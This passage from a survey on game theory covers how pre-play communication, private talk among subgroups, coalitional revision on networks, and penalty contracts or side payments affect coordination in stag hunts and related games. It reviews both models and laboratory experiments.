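Equilibrium theory doesn't determine which of these expectations is right. Every game has an equilibrium in which the listener ignores the speaker, so it doesn't matter what the speaker says. Farrell and Rabin call this outcome absurd when people share a language and have no reason to lie, but in Aumann's game the listener has reason to be suspicious.

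Jamison (2012), in *Valuable Cheap Talk and Equilibrium Selection*, rules out babbling by assuming that players can't ignore a credible announcement. The players talk for as long as they like. An announcement is credible if it is close to a best response, either to the current forecast of what the other player will do or to the average of the other's credible announcements so far. If the conversation settles down, it settles at a Nash equilibrium. If the players also avoid any way of talking that another way weakly dominates, the result is efficient. In Aumann's game, "I'll hunt stag" counts as credible under this test, even if an insincere hunter would say the same. The model therefore shows what talk can do if people treat self-committing promises as credible, but it doesn't settle the dispute over whether they do.

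Crawford models players as reasoning a few steps from a naive starting point, where speakers tell the truth and listeners choose at random, rather than assuming equilibrium.

- A speaker one step up faces a random listener. The hare then averages 7.5 and the stag 4.5, so this speaker announces the hare and hunts it.
- A listener one step up believes whatever the speaker announces.
- A speaker two steps up expects to meet that trusting listener, and so announces the stag and hunts it.
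- A listener two steps up expects an honest speaker, and so follows an announcement of the stag.

Two players who both reason at least two steps therefore hunt the stag. Crawford also objects that few people would assume a promise has no influence just because a liar might have made it. If a hunter thinks others may believe promises, Aumann's conclusion no longer follows.

### Pairs in the laboratory

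Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing*, tested whether the temptation to mislead makes a difference. At the University of Manchester, 160 people played ten rounds at computers, with a new opponent each time. In half the sessions, both players first completed the sentence "I intend to choose" and were told they didn't have to do what they announced. The choices had neutral labels but amounted to stag and hare. The experiment used two games. In both, players who hunted stag together earned 1,000 points each, and a player who hunted it alone earned 0. In the first game, a hare hunter earned 800 whatever the partner did. In the second, a hare hunter earned 700 if the partner also hunted hare and 900 if the partner hunted stag, and so had Aumann's reason to mislead.

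Without messages, both players chose the stag 2% of the time in the first game and 5.5% in the second. With messages, they did so 70% and 18.5% of the time. Players announced the stag at similar rates, about 86% of the time in the first game and 81% in the second, but they kept their agreements far more often in the first. Both players announced the stag 148 times in the first game, and both then hunted it 137 times (93%). In the second game they reached the same agreement 130 times and kept it 32 times (25%). About half of the individual players kept their word after such an agreement in the second game, so pairs did no better than if each player had tossed a coin. Clark and colleagues calculate that, given how the others behaved, the most profitable plan in that game was to announce the stag and hunt the hare.

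The second game is also slightly riskier, because hunting the stag is worthwhile only if a player is more than 7/8 sure that the partner will hunt it too, compared with 4/5 in the first. This difference seems too small to explain the gap, because the two games produced the same behaviour without messages and Charness found no effect from larger differences in risk.

Clark and colleagues tried a third game, in which a hare paid 900 if both players hunted hare and 700 if the partner hunted stag. As on the ring, players would want their partner to believe an announcement of the stag only if they meant to hunt it. Players mostly kept their agreements, 18 of 25 on the stag and 21 of 22 on the hare. But they announced the stag less than half the time, and play converged on the hare. Hunting hare together paid nearly as much as hunting stag together, so players had little to gain from proposing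 the better equilibrium and a lot to lose if the proposal failed. Neighbours on the ring at a = 2.5 have the same kind of incentive but face less risk. A player there gains by switching if they are more than 4/7 sure that the neighbour will switch too, compared with 3/4 in this game.

#### Before or after the sender chooses

Charness ran a larger experiment in Barcelona with 252 people, nearly all of them students, who played for ten periods in changing pairs. In each pair, one player, chosen at random, marked a written message saying which action they intended to take. Two stag hunters got 90 each, and two hare hunters got 70 each. A hare hunter whose partner hunted stag got 80, so a hare hunter always had a reason to mislead. Hunting stag alone paid 50, 10 or 0 in the three versions of the game, so stag was the better choice only if a player was more than 2/3, 6/7 or 7/8 sure that the partner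 would hunt it too.

When the sender marked the message before choosing an action, 95% of the messages announced stag. Both players then chose stag in 282 of 315 cases. Across all pairs, both players chose stag 86% of the time. The degree of risk made almost no difference. Without messages, both players chose stag in only 16% of pairs, and stag choices became rarer in later periods.

Charness then had the senders choose their own action before marking the message, as in the version of the story that Farrell had found compelling. The payoffs were those of the middle version, and the receiver still chose after reading the message. Both players now hunted stag in only 38% of pairs, although senders still announced stag 82% of the time. Senders who announced it had chosen it 57% of the time, compared with 94% when the message came first. Charness matched players within six groups of six, and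 the results varied widely between groups. Two groups almost always hunted stag, two soon gave it up and two never settled. On a cautious test that treats each group as a single observation, these results differ significantly from those with the message first, but not from those with no messages.

To check whether people simply felt bound by what they had written, the experiment also had 18 of the participants play a prisoner's dilemma with the same kind of message. Senders promised to cooperate in 71 of 90 cases and kept 7 of those promises. The receivers weren't fooled and cooperated after only 6 of the 71.

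#### Comparing the results

Charness also ran the Manchester group's second game in Barcelona, and an earlier game by Cooper and colleagues whose payoffs match those of the Manchester group's first game.

| Experiment | Who announces | Does a hare hunter gain if the partner hunts stag? | Both hunt stag without messages | Both hunt stag with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues, first game | both | no | 2% | 70% |
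| Clark and colleagues, second game | both | yes | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Charness, three versions together | one, before choosing | yes | 16% | 86% |
| Charness, middle version | one, after choosing | yes | 16% (all versions) | 38% |
| Charness, Manchester group's second game | one, before choosing | yes | not run | 84% |
| Charness, game by Cooper and colleagues | one, before choosing | no | not run | 72% |

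The second and fifth rows have the same payoffs, but the success rates are 18.5% and 84%. Charness suggests several possible reasons. In Manchester both players announced at once, which may have made the messages harder to interpret. The Barcelona messages were on paper instead of a screen, and the two groups of students may have had different ideas about what others would believe. No experiment has separated these explanations. The number of speakers alone can't account for the gap, because in the last eleven rounds of the original experiment by Cooper and colleagues, pairs reached the better equilibrium 0% of the time without messages, 53% with one speaker and 90% with two.

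Announcements can also conflict when both players speak. In the battle of the sexes, where each player prefers a different equilibrium, both may announce their favourite. Farrell and Rabin compare this to two people on a pavement who keep stepping the same way. They cite a result of Rabin's that, with enough rounds of talk, each player can expect at least the payoff from the other's favourite equilibrium, since either can always give in.

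The experiments count against the strong form of Aumann's conclusion. In every stag hunt tested both with and without messages, pairs reached the stag more often with them, even when a liar and an honest player would have said the same thing. Some results still support his reasoning. In Manchester, the temptation to mislead cut the rate at which pairs kept their agreements from 93% to 25%, and in Barcelona, talk helped much less when the sender had already made a choice. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words* compares talk with letting players see what their opponent did in the previous round, in three games. Both improved on no information, and which worked better depended systematically on the game.

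All these messages came from a fixed list. Crawford suggests that this makes talk less effective, because people using their own words could admit that hunting the stag is risky and explain why it is still worth trying. In an experiment by Dugar and Shahriar that Crawford reports, messages in the players' own words worked much better in the stag hunt than fixed ones.

### Public talk and private talk

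Two people can't hide their conversation from each other, but in a larger group some members can talk without the rest, and this changes which agreements are possible.

Blume (2025), in *Correlation through Language Games*, explains that if all the players hear every message and fully share a language, talk can only lead them to a Nash equilibrium or to a lottery over several Nash equilibria. In three-player matching pennies, players 1 and 2 therefore can't escape an average loss of half a penny by talking in public, since player 3 would hear any side they named and choose the other. The shared coin that lets them break even works only if they keep it private. Blume also cites a proof by Bárány that, with four or more players, direct talk among subsets of them can achieve whatever a mediator could arrange by sending each player a confidential recommendation.

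Moreno and Wooders (1998), in *An Experimental Study of Communication and Coordination in Noncooperative Games*, had people play three-player matching pennies. If all three chose the same side, players 1 and 2 received $7.50 each; otherwise player 3 received $15. The players were anonymous and had 15 minutes to chat freely before playing once, in one window that all three could read and one for each pair. In 69 groups, players 1 and 2 chose the same side 59 times and won 31 times. Their 45% win rate was close to the 50% expected if they secretly shared a coin flip, and well above the 25% expected in the equilibrium where everyone randomises separately. Statistical tests rejected any mixture of the game's Nash equilibria as an explanation of the results. The coalition-proof agreement, in which players 1 and 2 share a coin flip, fitted the results once the researchers allowed for mistakes.

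Few of the ten failures came from broken promises. The chat records show that three players chose a different side from the one they had agreed on, while in four failures a last-minute proposal to change sides left the partner unsure. In a follow-up, other people played three times with new partners, and the estimated rate of mistakes fell from about 15% in first plays to 3% in later ones. Players 1 and 2 always win or lose together, so neither has any reason to mislead the other. The experiment is therefore a fair test of whether a pair can coordinate in secret, but not of whether people believe promises that a liar might also make.

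With only two players, nobody can be left out of an agreement, but Blume shows that gaps in understanding can have some of the same effect. In this version of Chicken, two cautious players get 4 each, a bold player facing a cautious one gets 5 and leaves the other with 2, and two bold players get nothing. If they understand each other perfectly, the most they can both expect is 3.5, by exchanging random messages to decide whose turn it is to be bold. Suppose instead that one is a doctor and the other a lawyer. Each picks one of two technical terms at random, and each has a 2/3 chance of understanding the other's. A player who understands follows the rule about turns, and a player who doesn't is cautious. Sometimes, then, both are cautious, which raises the average payoff to 11/3, or about 3.67. Neither gains by departing from the plan, because a player who has missed the message can't tell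 whose turn it is, though the other player may know.

#### When private talk undoes a good agreement

Secrecy helped players 1 and 2 against an opponent, but it can also ruin an agreement that would have been good for everybody. *Whom are you talking with* (Grandjean, Mantovani and colleagues, 2014) shows this in an experiment with three players who each choose X or Y. The payoffs depend only on how many players choose Y, so the game has a potential.

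| Players choosing Y | Payoff to each X player | Payoff to each Y player | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −8 |
| 2 | 0 | 16 | 8 |
| 3 | – | 4 | 12 |

All-X and all-Y are both Nash equilibria, and all-X pays twice as much. But two players can double their payoffs by switching from X to Y together, and neither would want to switch back. The third player, left with 0, would then switch to Y too, leaving everyone with 4. The poorer equilibrium, all-Y, is the only coalition-proof one.

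Grandjean and colleagues argue that the players can rely on an agreement to choose X if all talk is public, because no pair can then arrange to deviate together. If pairs can talk privately, the agreement isn't credible. Even if everyone promised X to both of the others and kept the promise, any player could gain by privately proposing Y to one of them, so nobody can trust the promises they hear. Aumann's problem doesn't arise when all talk is public, since a player who intends to choose Y doesn't want to persuade both of the others to choose X. The experiment therefore separates the fear of being left out of a private deal from the fear of an insincere proposal.

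The participants (210, according to UniData's data record) played eight rounds in changing groups. Some couldn't communicate, some sent one public message, some sent a separate private message to each partner, and some did both. In each message, the sender announced X or Y.

- Without messages, players often failed to coordinate at first and soon moved to all-Y.
- With public messages only, more than half the groups played all-X, and the share held steady from round to round.
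- With private messages, whether or not there were public ones as well, most groups ended up at all-Y.

Lying was common in the private conversations. Players tried to persuade one partner to choose X while agreeing on Y with the other. This often worked, mainly in the early rounds, because some people trusted messages they had no good reason to trust. The version published in 2017, *Communication structure and coalition-proofness*, reports the same pattern: private messages still affected beliefs and choices, though in theory players should ignore them. Adding a public conversation to the private ones didn't preserve the good equilibrium, so a group that wants to protect such an agreement would have to prevent private talk as well as encourage public talk.

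In a laboratory bargaining experiment by Baron, Bowen and Nunnari, coalitions formed more often and lasted longer when people could communicate, whether publicly or privately. Private communication led to more bare-majority coalitions and fewer that included everyone.

#### Talking only to neighbours

*An Experimental Study on the Effects of Communication, Credibility, and Clustering*, by Charness, Feri and colleagues, reports sessions with 432 people in Cologne in 2015 and 2016. Most of the treatments placed people in networks of eight. Each person had four neighbours and could send messages only to them, for 90 seconds before each of 40 periods. Each person then played with one neighbour, chosen at random, without knowing what that neighbour had heard from others. The game was a stag hunt with a third action added. If both players chose the third action, their total payoff was the highest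 in the game, but a player who chose it alone got nothing, and another action always paid the chooser more. A selfish player would therefore not choose it even after promising to, just as a selfish player would not cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.

When people could write freely, they reached this best joint outcome well over 90% of the time. When they could send only a letter naming an action, or nothing, the rate ended below 20%. The single-letter messages raised cooperation in a treatment without networks, where people communicated only with the person they were about to play. Charness and colleagues attribute the difference to credibility, finding that people believe free-form messages more. Their model assumes that players like efficient outcomes for their own sake.

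This result goes against the rule that a credible promise must at least be self-committing. It also contrasts with the Barcelona prisoner's dilemma, where senders kept 7 of 71 promises. The two experiments differ in more than the kind of message, but the gap between free writing and single letters appeared within the same game. Cooperation was also higher in networks where none of a person's neighbours were linked to each other. There, fewer messages go to people who have already heard the proposal, so it reaches the whole group sooner.

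## Whether the better equilibrium spreads and lasts

Suppose the members of a group agree to leave a poor equilibrium, believe each other, and all switch. Everyone else can then revise their choices too, alone or in groups of their own, and some of them occasionally make mistakes. The payoffs are those of the ring game, but on any network. For each link, both players get a if they both chose A, 1 if they both chose B, and nothing otherwise.

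### A group that gains also holds

Take a group that leaves all-B for A, and let p be the share of a member's links that lead to other members. As before, the member gains if

p > 1/a.

After the switch, the member compares A and B as any single player does, and stays on A if

p > 1/(1 + a).

If every member of a group gains, no member wants to leave, because the share of a player's links that must be inside the group for the player to stay, 1/(1 + a), is always smaller than the share needed to gain, 1/a. At a = 2.5, a player needs 40% of their links inside the group to gain and about 29% to stay.

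Several members wouldn't switch back to B together either, because B never gives a player more than 1 per link and every member now averages more than that. Later switches by outsiders can't change this, because a neighbour who moves to A only raises a member's payoff from A. Newton and Angus prove that if the group is small enough to act together, all its members play A in every profile where play can settle.

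### Cliques that switch and stop there

A clique is a group in which everyone is linked to everyone else. Suppose the population consists of cliques of m players, and each player also has one link to someone in another clique. A share (m − 1)/m of each player's links is then inside the clique, so a clique gains by switching when a exceeds m/(m − 1). For cliques of five, this threshold is 1.25, compared with 2 on the ring for any group smaller than the whole population.

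The next clique doesn't automatically switch to A. A player there with one outside neighbour on A gets a from choosing A and m − 1 from staying with the clique on B. In a clique of five, a must exceed 4 before anyone switches alone. If a is between 1.25 and 4, A spreads only if one clique after another agrees to adopt it. The first clique's switch helps very little, because it raises the payoff from A only for the one player linked to it. The other four still need a > 1.25.

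Part of a clique can also start the change. If j members switch, each gets a × (j − 1) instead of m, so with m = 5, a must exceed 1.67 for a group of four, 2.5 for a group of three, and 5 for a pair. The remaining members then join one at a time.

Reich (2026) studies a related model in *The Architecture of Social Networks and the Diffusion of Innovations*. Each person adopts an innovation if more than a fraction Q of their neighbours do, and certain groups can decide together. In one example, there are two cliques of four, each person has one link to the other clique, and only the first clique can decide together. At Q = 0.3, the first clique adopts because three of each member's four neighbours are in the clique. The second clique does not adopt, because only one of each member's four neighbours has adopted.

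Reich then weakens one link inside each clique and adds weak links between the cliques, so that two people in each clique have 3/8 of their connections outside it. At Q = 0.3 the first clique still adopts, but now those two people in the second clique follow on their own, and the other two follow them. At Q = 0.7 the first clique adopts in the original network, but nobody adopts in the altered one, because those two people have only 5/8 of their connections inside their clique, which is less than 0.7.

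Reich proves a general version for networks that can be ranked by insularity, meaning how far people concentrate their links on a narrow set of others. If the same groups can decide together in two such networks, there is a cutoff for Q. Below it, the less insular network has at least as much adoption, and from the cutoff upwards it has at most as much. An innovation that is useful with few other users can spread from person to person, but one that needs many users has to start with an agreement, and agreements work best in tight groups. Organisers of sanitation campaigns, for example, bring neighbouring households together to commit jointly to building latrines, and Reich cites a field experiment in which encouraging such commitments raised adoption.

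#### What can keep the better choice out

In Stephen Morris's 2000 model of contagion, where people decide alone, a set of people can block an innovation if each of them has at least a share 1 − Q of their links inside the set. No one in the set will be the first member to adopt the innovation, even if everyone outside has adopted it.

Reich shows that when groups can decide together, every such group within the set must also contain someone with at least 1 − Q of their links to members of the set outside the group. In one example, ten people each have at least half their links among the ten, so if they decide individually, they can block any innovation with Q of 1/2 or more. But four of them can act together, and none of the four has more than a third of their links to the other six, so the ten can block only innovations with Q of 2/3 or more.

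In Reich's model, the old option gives the same payoff whatever others do, so people who adopt the new one alone and people who adopt it together face the same threshold Q. In the ring game, by contrast, B loses value as neighbours leave it, so a follower needs only 1/(1 + a) of their links on A, while the members of a group that starts from all-B need 1/a.

### Rising potential against joint gain

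Newton and Sercombe compare how strongly rising potential and joint decisions influence play across different payoffs and networks. The ring game's payoffs allow an exact comparison.

Suppose a group switches to A from all-B. Let e be the number of links inside the group, and let D be the sum of its members' links, which counts each inside link twice. The inside links now add a each to P instead of 1, and the links to outsiders add nothing, so

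change in P = a × e − (D − e).

P therefore rises when e/D is greater than 1/(1 + a). A single player applies the same threshold to their own links, but here the members' links are pooled. Peyton Young calls a group close-knit if a similar ratio is high for every part of the group, including the whole. The ratio is the number of links between the part's members and anyone in the group, divided by the sum of those members' link counts. If all these ratios exceed 1/(1 + a), P is higher when the whole group plays A than when any part of it switches back to B. *On the existence of highly organized communities in networks of locally interacting agents* (2023) reports Young's result that an innovation eventually reaches everyone in networks where each person belongs to a close-knit group of limited size.

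If every member has the same share p of its links inside the group, e/D is p/2, and P rises only when p exceeds 2/(1 + a). All the members gain when p exceeds 1/a, which is a weaker requirement whenever a is above 1. Such a group can therefore agree to switch at values of a where individual choices would tend to take it back to B. When shares are unequal, agreement can instead be the stricter requirement, because the member with the smallest share can refuse.

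| Group that switches from all-B | All members gain if a exceeds | P rises if a exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Two neighbours on the ring | 2 | 3 |
| A clique of five, one outside link each | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Ten neighbours on a long ring | 2 | 1.22 |
| A five-by-five block on a square grid | 2 | 1.5 |
| Ten connected players, four links each, no loops | 4 | 3.44 |

In the last row, somebody always has only one link inside the group, and neither route is easy. Large random networks have this structure locally. Newton and Angus prove that in a random network where everyone has d links and a is below d − 1, the number of mistakes needed to reach all-A grows without bound as the population grows, even if groups of some fixed size can act together.

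Payoffs matter as much as the network. Suppose B gives 1 per link whatever the neighbour does, as hunting hare does in the stag hunt, and a lies between 1 and 2. The members of a group still gain by switching to A together when each has more than 1/a of their links inside the group. But the switch lowers P by 2 − a for each inside link and by 1 for each link to an outsider, so P falls for every group on every network. Groups can still introduce A, but individual mistakes will tend to remove it.

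### What mistakes do in the long run

Logit choice is a common model of mistakes. Players revise one at a time, and the reviser picks each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × its payoff). Mistakes become rarer as β grows, and a mistake that loses more payoff is always less likely than one that loses less.

Under this rule, if profiles x and y differ only in one player's choice, the chance of moving from x to y divided by the chance of moving from y to x is exp(β × the mover's gain from x to y). In a potential game that gain is P(y) − P(x), so in the long run play spends time at each profile in proportion to exp(β × P). As β grows, play spends nearly all its time at the potential maximisers, a result that Konishi and colleagues credit to Lawrence Blume's 1993 work.

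This is a problem in Aumann's stag hunt, where P is 0 when both hunt hare, −7 when they hunt different animals and −6 when both hunt stag. Suppose the hunters agree to hunt stag, believe each other and keep the agreement, except for logit mistakes with β = 3.

1. In each round one hunter, chosen at random, revises. Taking a hare costs that hunter only 1, so it happens about once in 21 rounds.
2. The partner is now alone with the stag. If the partner revises next, they almost certainly leave too, since waiting alone pays 0 against 7. If the first hunter revises next, they usually return.
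3. The two cases are about equally likely, and on average the agreement lasts about 43 rounds.
4. Getting back requires someone to give up 7, which takes about 2.7 billion rounds on average.

Hunting stag is a strong equilibrium, so no player or pair ever had a reason to abandon it. It still erodes because players are much more likely to leave it by mistake than to return to it by mistake. If mistakes were rarer, the agreement would last longer, but the wait for its return would grow by far more.

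On the ring, mistakes favour the better equilibrium because all-A maximises P for every a above 1. When all eight players are on B, one mistaken switch to A can be enough to move the ring to all-A, if the neighbours revise before that player switches back. Undoing all-A takes at least four mistakes close together in time, one at every second seat, because two adjacent players who are both on A never want to leave it.

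### What changes when groups can move too

Models like these treat a profitable joint move as two simultaneous mistakes. If one mistake has a small probability ε, two together have a probability of about ε², so as mistakes become rare, an agreement that benefits both players becomes far less likely than a single mistake that hurts one of them. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (Newton, 2012) reverses this ordering, making joint moves that benefit all participants more likely than harmful moves by one player.

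An earlier draft, Newton (2008), shows that in two-player games the process selects equilibria first by efficiency and only then by risk dominance. In Aumann's game, the hunters can switch from hare to stag by agreement but can return only by mistake, so the process selects the stag equilibrium. When each player prefers a different equilibrium, no agreement to switch between them benefits both, so risk dominance determines the selection, as before.

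The draft also uses a contracting game that can describe one property company and several building contractors. If the company and a contractor agree on terms, their respective payoffs are 5 and 1, 3 and 3, or 1 and 5. With one contractor, the standard model selects the equal split. As contractors are added, the model tends to favour terms that are worse for the company, although more competition among contractors ought to help the company. With three contractors, the equal split results if profitable joint moves are likelier than single mistakes. If mistakes become even rarer, the company gets its preferred terms.

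Whether joint moves restore an agreement in practice depends on how often people talk compared with how often they make mistakes. Suppose that once the two stag hunters are back on hares, they take a thousand rounds on average to talk and return to the stag. With β = 3, they spend only about 4% of their time on the stag, because each agreement lasts 43 rounds. With β = 10, a hunter leaves the stag by mistake about once in 22,000 rounds, an agreement lasts about 44,000, and they spend 98% of their time on the stag. Newton argues for treating joint moves as rare but not negligible, because people have little time to discuss any one of the many games they play and large groups find it harder to agree than small ones.

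*Coalitional stochastic stability in games, networks and markets* (Sawa, 2014) models individual and joint revisions as a single process, in which the chance of a change depends on how much it improves the revisers' payoffs. The model covers ordinary games, network formation and simple exchange economies.

#### Teams of the wrong size

Joint moves can also leave different parts of a population on different choices permanently. Newton and Angus show this for cliques in which each player has one outside link. In their version of the game, B gives a payoff of 1 per link whatever the neighbour chooses, a is between 1 and 2, and P is highest at all-B. Suppose groups of up to k players can act together, and a clique has m players, with m greater than k.

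- A player wants A once about m/a of their neighbours have chosen it. Starting from B, k players can supply part of that number by agreement, so the move to A takes about m/a − k mistakes.
- Going from A to B takes about m − m/a mistakes.
- The two are equal when m = k × a/(2 − a). Smaller cliques tend to end up on A and larger ones on B.

With k = 8 and a = 4/3, the balance is at 16. Newton and Angus's exact bounds, which allow for the outside neighbours, put cliques of nine or ten on A and cliques of eighteen or more on B. Cliques of up to eight can switch as a whole, so the earlier condition, a > m/(m − 1), applies to them. A clique of five plays A even if its outside neighbours play B, while a clique of three switches to B if a single outside neighbour plays B. Newton and Angus suggest that, in organisations, members' caution can end a risky but efficient practice in a team that is too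 large, and outside pressure can end it in one that is too small.

### How long the better choice takes to spread

With the ring game's payoffs, all-A is the long-run outcome with or without joint moves, but the time it takes to get there can be very different. Newton and Angus start with everyone playing B on a square grid and count the mistakes needed for A to start spreading.

| Value of a | Individuals only | Groups of up to four |
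|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 to 3 | 2 | 0 |

If two players at opposite corners of a two-by-two block switch to A by mistake, the other two will follow, and the block then holds if players act alone. At a = 1.4, though, each member gets 2.8, while two neighbours who return to B together get 3 each. Small groups therefore break up the block, and A needs a three-by-three block to survive. The central player in that block already has the highest possible payoff and won't leave, the four players beside the centre won't leave without the centre, and the corners won't leave without those four. The larger block takes three mistakes to form instead of two, so if mistakes have a probability of 1%, the wait is about a hundred times longer.

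This slowing effect requires blocks that survive individual revision but that a group would give up. Neither the ring nor a network in which everyone is linked to everyone else has such blocks, because individual revision without mistakes always ends at all-A or all-B. In other networks, a single addition can change the result. Newton and Angus, for example, attach a clique of ten players to a grid, with a close to 1. When players act alone, the clique is the hardest place for A to enter, requiring four mistakes. When groups of nine can form, one mistake inside the clique is enough for the other nine players to follow. A then spreads to the grid, and no step takes more than two mistakes.

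They also simulated the process, with a 1% chance of a mistake, on artificial networks and on two real ones: friendships among the 34 members of a karate club, and gifts of taro among 22 households in a Papuan village. The table gives the average number of revisions before nearly everyone played A. "Over" marks averages that include runs they stopped early.

| Network | a = 1.1, alone | a = 1.1, groups of up to 4 | a = 2, alone | a = 2, groups of up to 4 |
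|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square grid | over 78,628 | over 200,000 | over 78,628 | 1,467 |
| Ring | 41,500 | 71,005 | 41,500 | 1,045 |
| Karate club | 55,758 | over 182,833 | 4,740 | 469 |
| Taro exchange | over 182,425 | 29,793 | 928 | 160 |

When A is twice as good as B, small groups speed up A's spread in all four networks. When A is only 10% better, they slow it down in three of the four. The theory predicts no large slowdown on the ring. Part of the difference there may arise simply because groups take turns as well as individuals, so the one player who needs to move next gets fewer chances.

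In Reich's model, by contrast, letting more groups decide together never reduces adoption, and Newton and Angus find no slowing effect in their stag hunt either. In both models, the old choice gives the same payoff whatever others do, so people gain nothing extra by returning to it as a group. Small groups can hold back a better choice only where the old one is also worth more when others choose it, as with a shared language or file format.

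## Making an agreement hold when it would not hold by itself

Sometimes a group can gain by acting together but can't keep the gain. In a two-player game from Konishi and colleagues with prisoner's dilemma payoffs, moving together from a to b raises each player's payoff from 0 to 1, but either player can then return to a, getting 2 and leaving the other with −3.

The agreement will hold only if somebody changes the game. A penalty or a payment changes the players' payoffs, while a mediator or another round of play lets each player's move depend on what the other does. The agreement on b can then be an equilibrium of the new game, although either player would break it in the original.

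### Agreeing in advance to a penalty

Suppose both players sign a contract under which anyone who chooses a forfeits an amount r. A player who goes back from b to a then gets 2 − r, so the agreement holds once r is above 1. If r is between 1 and 3, the old equilibrium also remains, because a player who moves to b alone loses 3 and saves only the forfeit r. Once r is above 3, choosing b is better whatever the other player does.

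The penalty depends only on a player's own choice, so the game still has a potential. The joint move to b lowers P by 4 without the penalty and changes it by 2r − 4 with it.

| Penalty r | Both choose a | Alone on a | Alone on b | Both choose b | Equilibria | P is highest at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | −3 | 1 | both a | both a |
| 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −3 | 1 | both a, both b | both a |
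| 2.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 | −3 | 1 | both a, both b | both b |
| 4 | −4 | −2 | −3 | 1 | both b | both b |

At 1.5 the players have turned their dilemma into a stag hunt, so they have to believe each other, and under logit mistakes play would be at a most of the time. At 4 they don't need to believe each other.

Fligler (2026), in *Preplay Losing Contracts*, recommends the larger kind of penalty, set slightly above the most a player could gain by defecting, whatever the others might do. For example, two suspects each serve one year if neither confesses and five if both do. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves ten. Confessing shortens a suspect's sentence by one year if the other stays silent and by five if the other confesses, so they agree beforehand that anyone who confesses will serve six extra years. Both then stay silent, and neither serves the extra time.

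Since nobody pays the penalty in equilibrium, raising it does no harm unless someone defects by mistake. But the players must first sign. If the contract binds whoever signs it, one player can refuse and get 2 when the other signs and chooses b. Fligler's solution is a contract that takes effect only if everyone signs. A player who refuses then gets 0 instead of 1 if the other signs, and a player who signs loses nothing if the other refuses.

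Somebody outside the group must also collect the forfeited money or destroy it. Fligler shows why with three players who get 7, 7 and 11 if all cooperate, and 16, 5 and 3 if only player 1 defects. Suppose player 1 promises to pay player 2 a penalty of 10 for defecting. Defecting would then leave player 1 with 6, less than the 7 from cooperating, but player 2 would have 15 and could offer to hand back 4 if player 1 defects. They would finish with 10 and 11 instead of 7 each, and player 3 would drop from 11 to 3. If the 10 left the group, players 1 and 2 would have only 11 to share, less than the 14 they get by cooperating.

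### When a subgroup writes its own contract

A penalty that deters each player from switching strategies alone may not deter two players from switching together. Fligler gives a three-player game in which everyone gets 8 if all choose the first of two strategies. If two players switch to the second, they get 11 each and the third gets 1. A player who switches alone gets 3. Fligler's rule sets the penalty for the second strategy at 2. The first strategy is then better for each player whatever the others do, but two players who switch together still get 9 each, more than the 8 they get if nobody switches.

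If those two can only talk, their plan fails, because either would get 10 by going back. If they can also sign contracts, each can agree to forfeit more than 1 for going back, and their plan holds. The original contract therefore stops only subgroups that can't bind their members. A penalty of 3 would stop both kinds of subgroup, since the pair would then get only 8 each.

Fligler proves that this problem doesn't arise in an n-player prisoner's dilemma. The definition used is demanding because any two players must face a prisoner's dilemma between themselves, whatever the other players do. The argument when each player has two strategies is as follows.

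1. A player who defects alone loses by it, because the penalty exceeds any possible gain.
2. If several players defect together, each of them gets less than if they had all cooperated, even before paying the penalty. This follows from the definition.
3. Players who go on cooperating also lose when others defect, so a group can't gain by having some members defect and share the proceeds.

Joint cooperation is thus the only Nash equilibrium, and it is a strong equilibrium even if members can compensate one another. With more than two levels of cooperation, the penalty for choosing a given level is the sum of the largest possible gains from each step down to that level. The result also holds when a budget or regulation has removed some players' most cooperative options, in which case the players cooperate as far as they still can. A player who signed might then owe a penalty for something unavoidable,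 so Fligler also gives a version with smaller penalties that keeps signing worthwhile.

The definition excludes many familiar cases. In the usual linear public goods game, where the group multiplies contributions and shares them equally, the definition requires each person to get back more than half of every unit contributed, so with ten people the multiplier must be above 5. The penalty also works in cases the theorem does not cover. In this game, a penalty just large enough to stop one person from withholding also stops any group, because each further person who withholds reduces what everyone in the group gets back.

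### Payments between the players

Players could also promise to pay each other for keeping the agreement. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000) studies a game in which two people decide whether to contribute to something they share. Each gets 2 if both contribute and 0 if neither does. If only one contributes, that person gets −1 and the other gets 4. If each promises to pay the other 2 for contributing, neither gains by refusing to contribute.

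But the players also choose their promises, and these promises aren't in equilibrium. Suppose the column player has promised 2 for the row player's contribution. The row player does better by offering 1.1 for each contribution that either of them makes than by promising the same in return.

| | Column contributes | Column doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Row contributes** | 1.8, 2.2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| **Row doesn't** | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

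The row player now does better by not contributing, whatever the column player does, and the column player's best reply is to contribute. The row player gets 2.9 instead of 2, and the total payoff falls from 4 to 3.

Jackson and Wilkie turn this into a test for two-player games. They calculate how much each player could secure if only that player could make offers, which is 3 in this game. An outcome can hold only if it gives both players at least that much, and no outcome here does. The test can also rule out an efficient equilibrium that existed without binding promises, so the power to make them can leave players worse off. Their results are more favourable with three or more players.

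In Konishi and colleagues' game, by contrast, side payments can support the agreement on b. A lone b player loses 3 while the other gains 2, so buying the other's cooperation and then defecting is never profitable, and a player who was the only one making offers could secure just 0. Each player can promise to pay the other 1 if they go back to a while the other stays on b, which removes the gain from going back. These promises pass Jackson and Wilkie's full test, which also takes account of the payments already promised.

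A promise to pay can also work as a threat. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, describe two drivers heading for each other. The total payoff is highest when driver 1 swerves and driver 2 goes straight, which gives them 1 and 2. If only driver 2 swerves, they get 2 and 0. If both swerve they get nothing, and if both go straight they lose 10 each. Driver 1 promises to pay driver 2 20 units if driver 1 swerves and driver 2 doesn't. Going straight is then better for driver 1 whatever driver 2 does, so driver 2 has to swerve. Driver 1 gets 2 instead of 1 and never pays the 20, but the total falls from 3 to 2.

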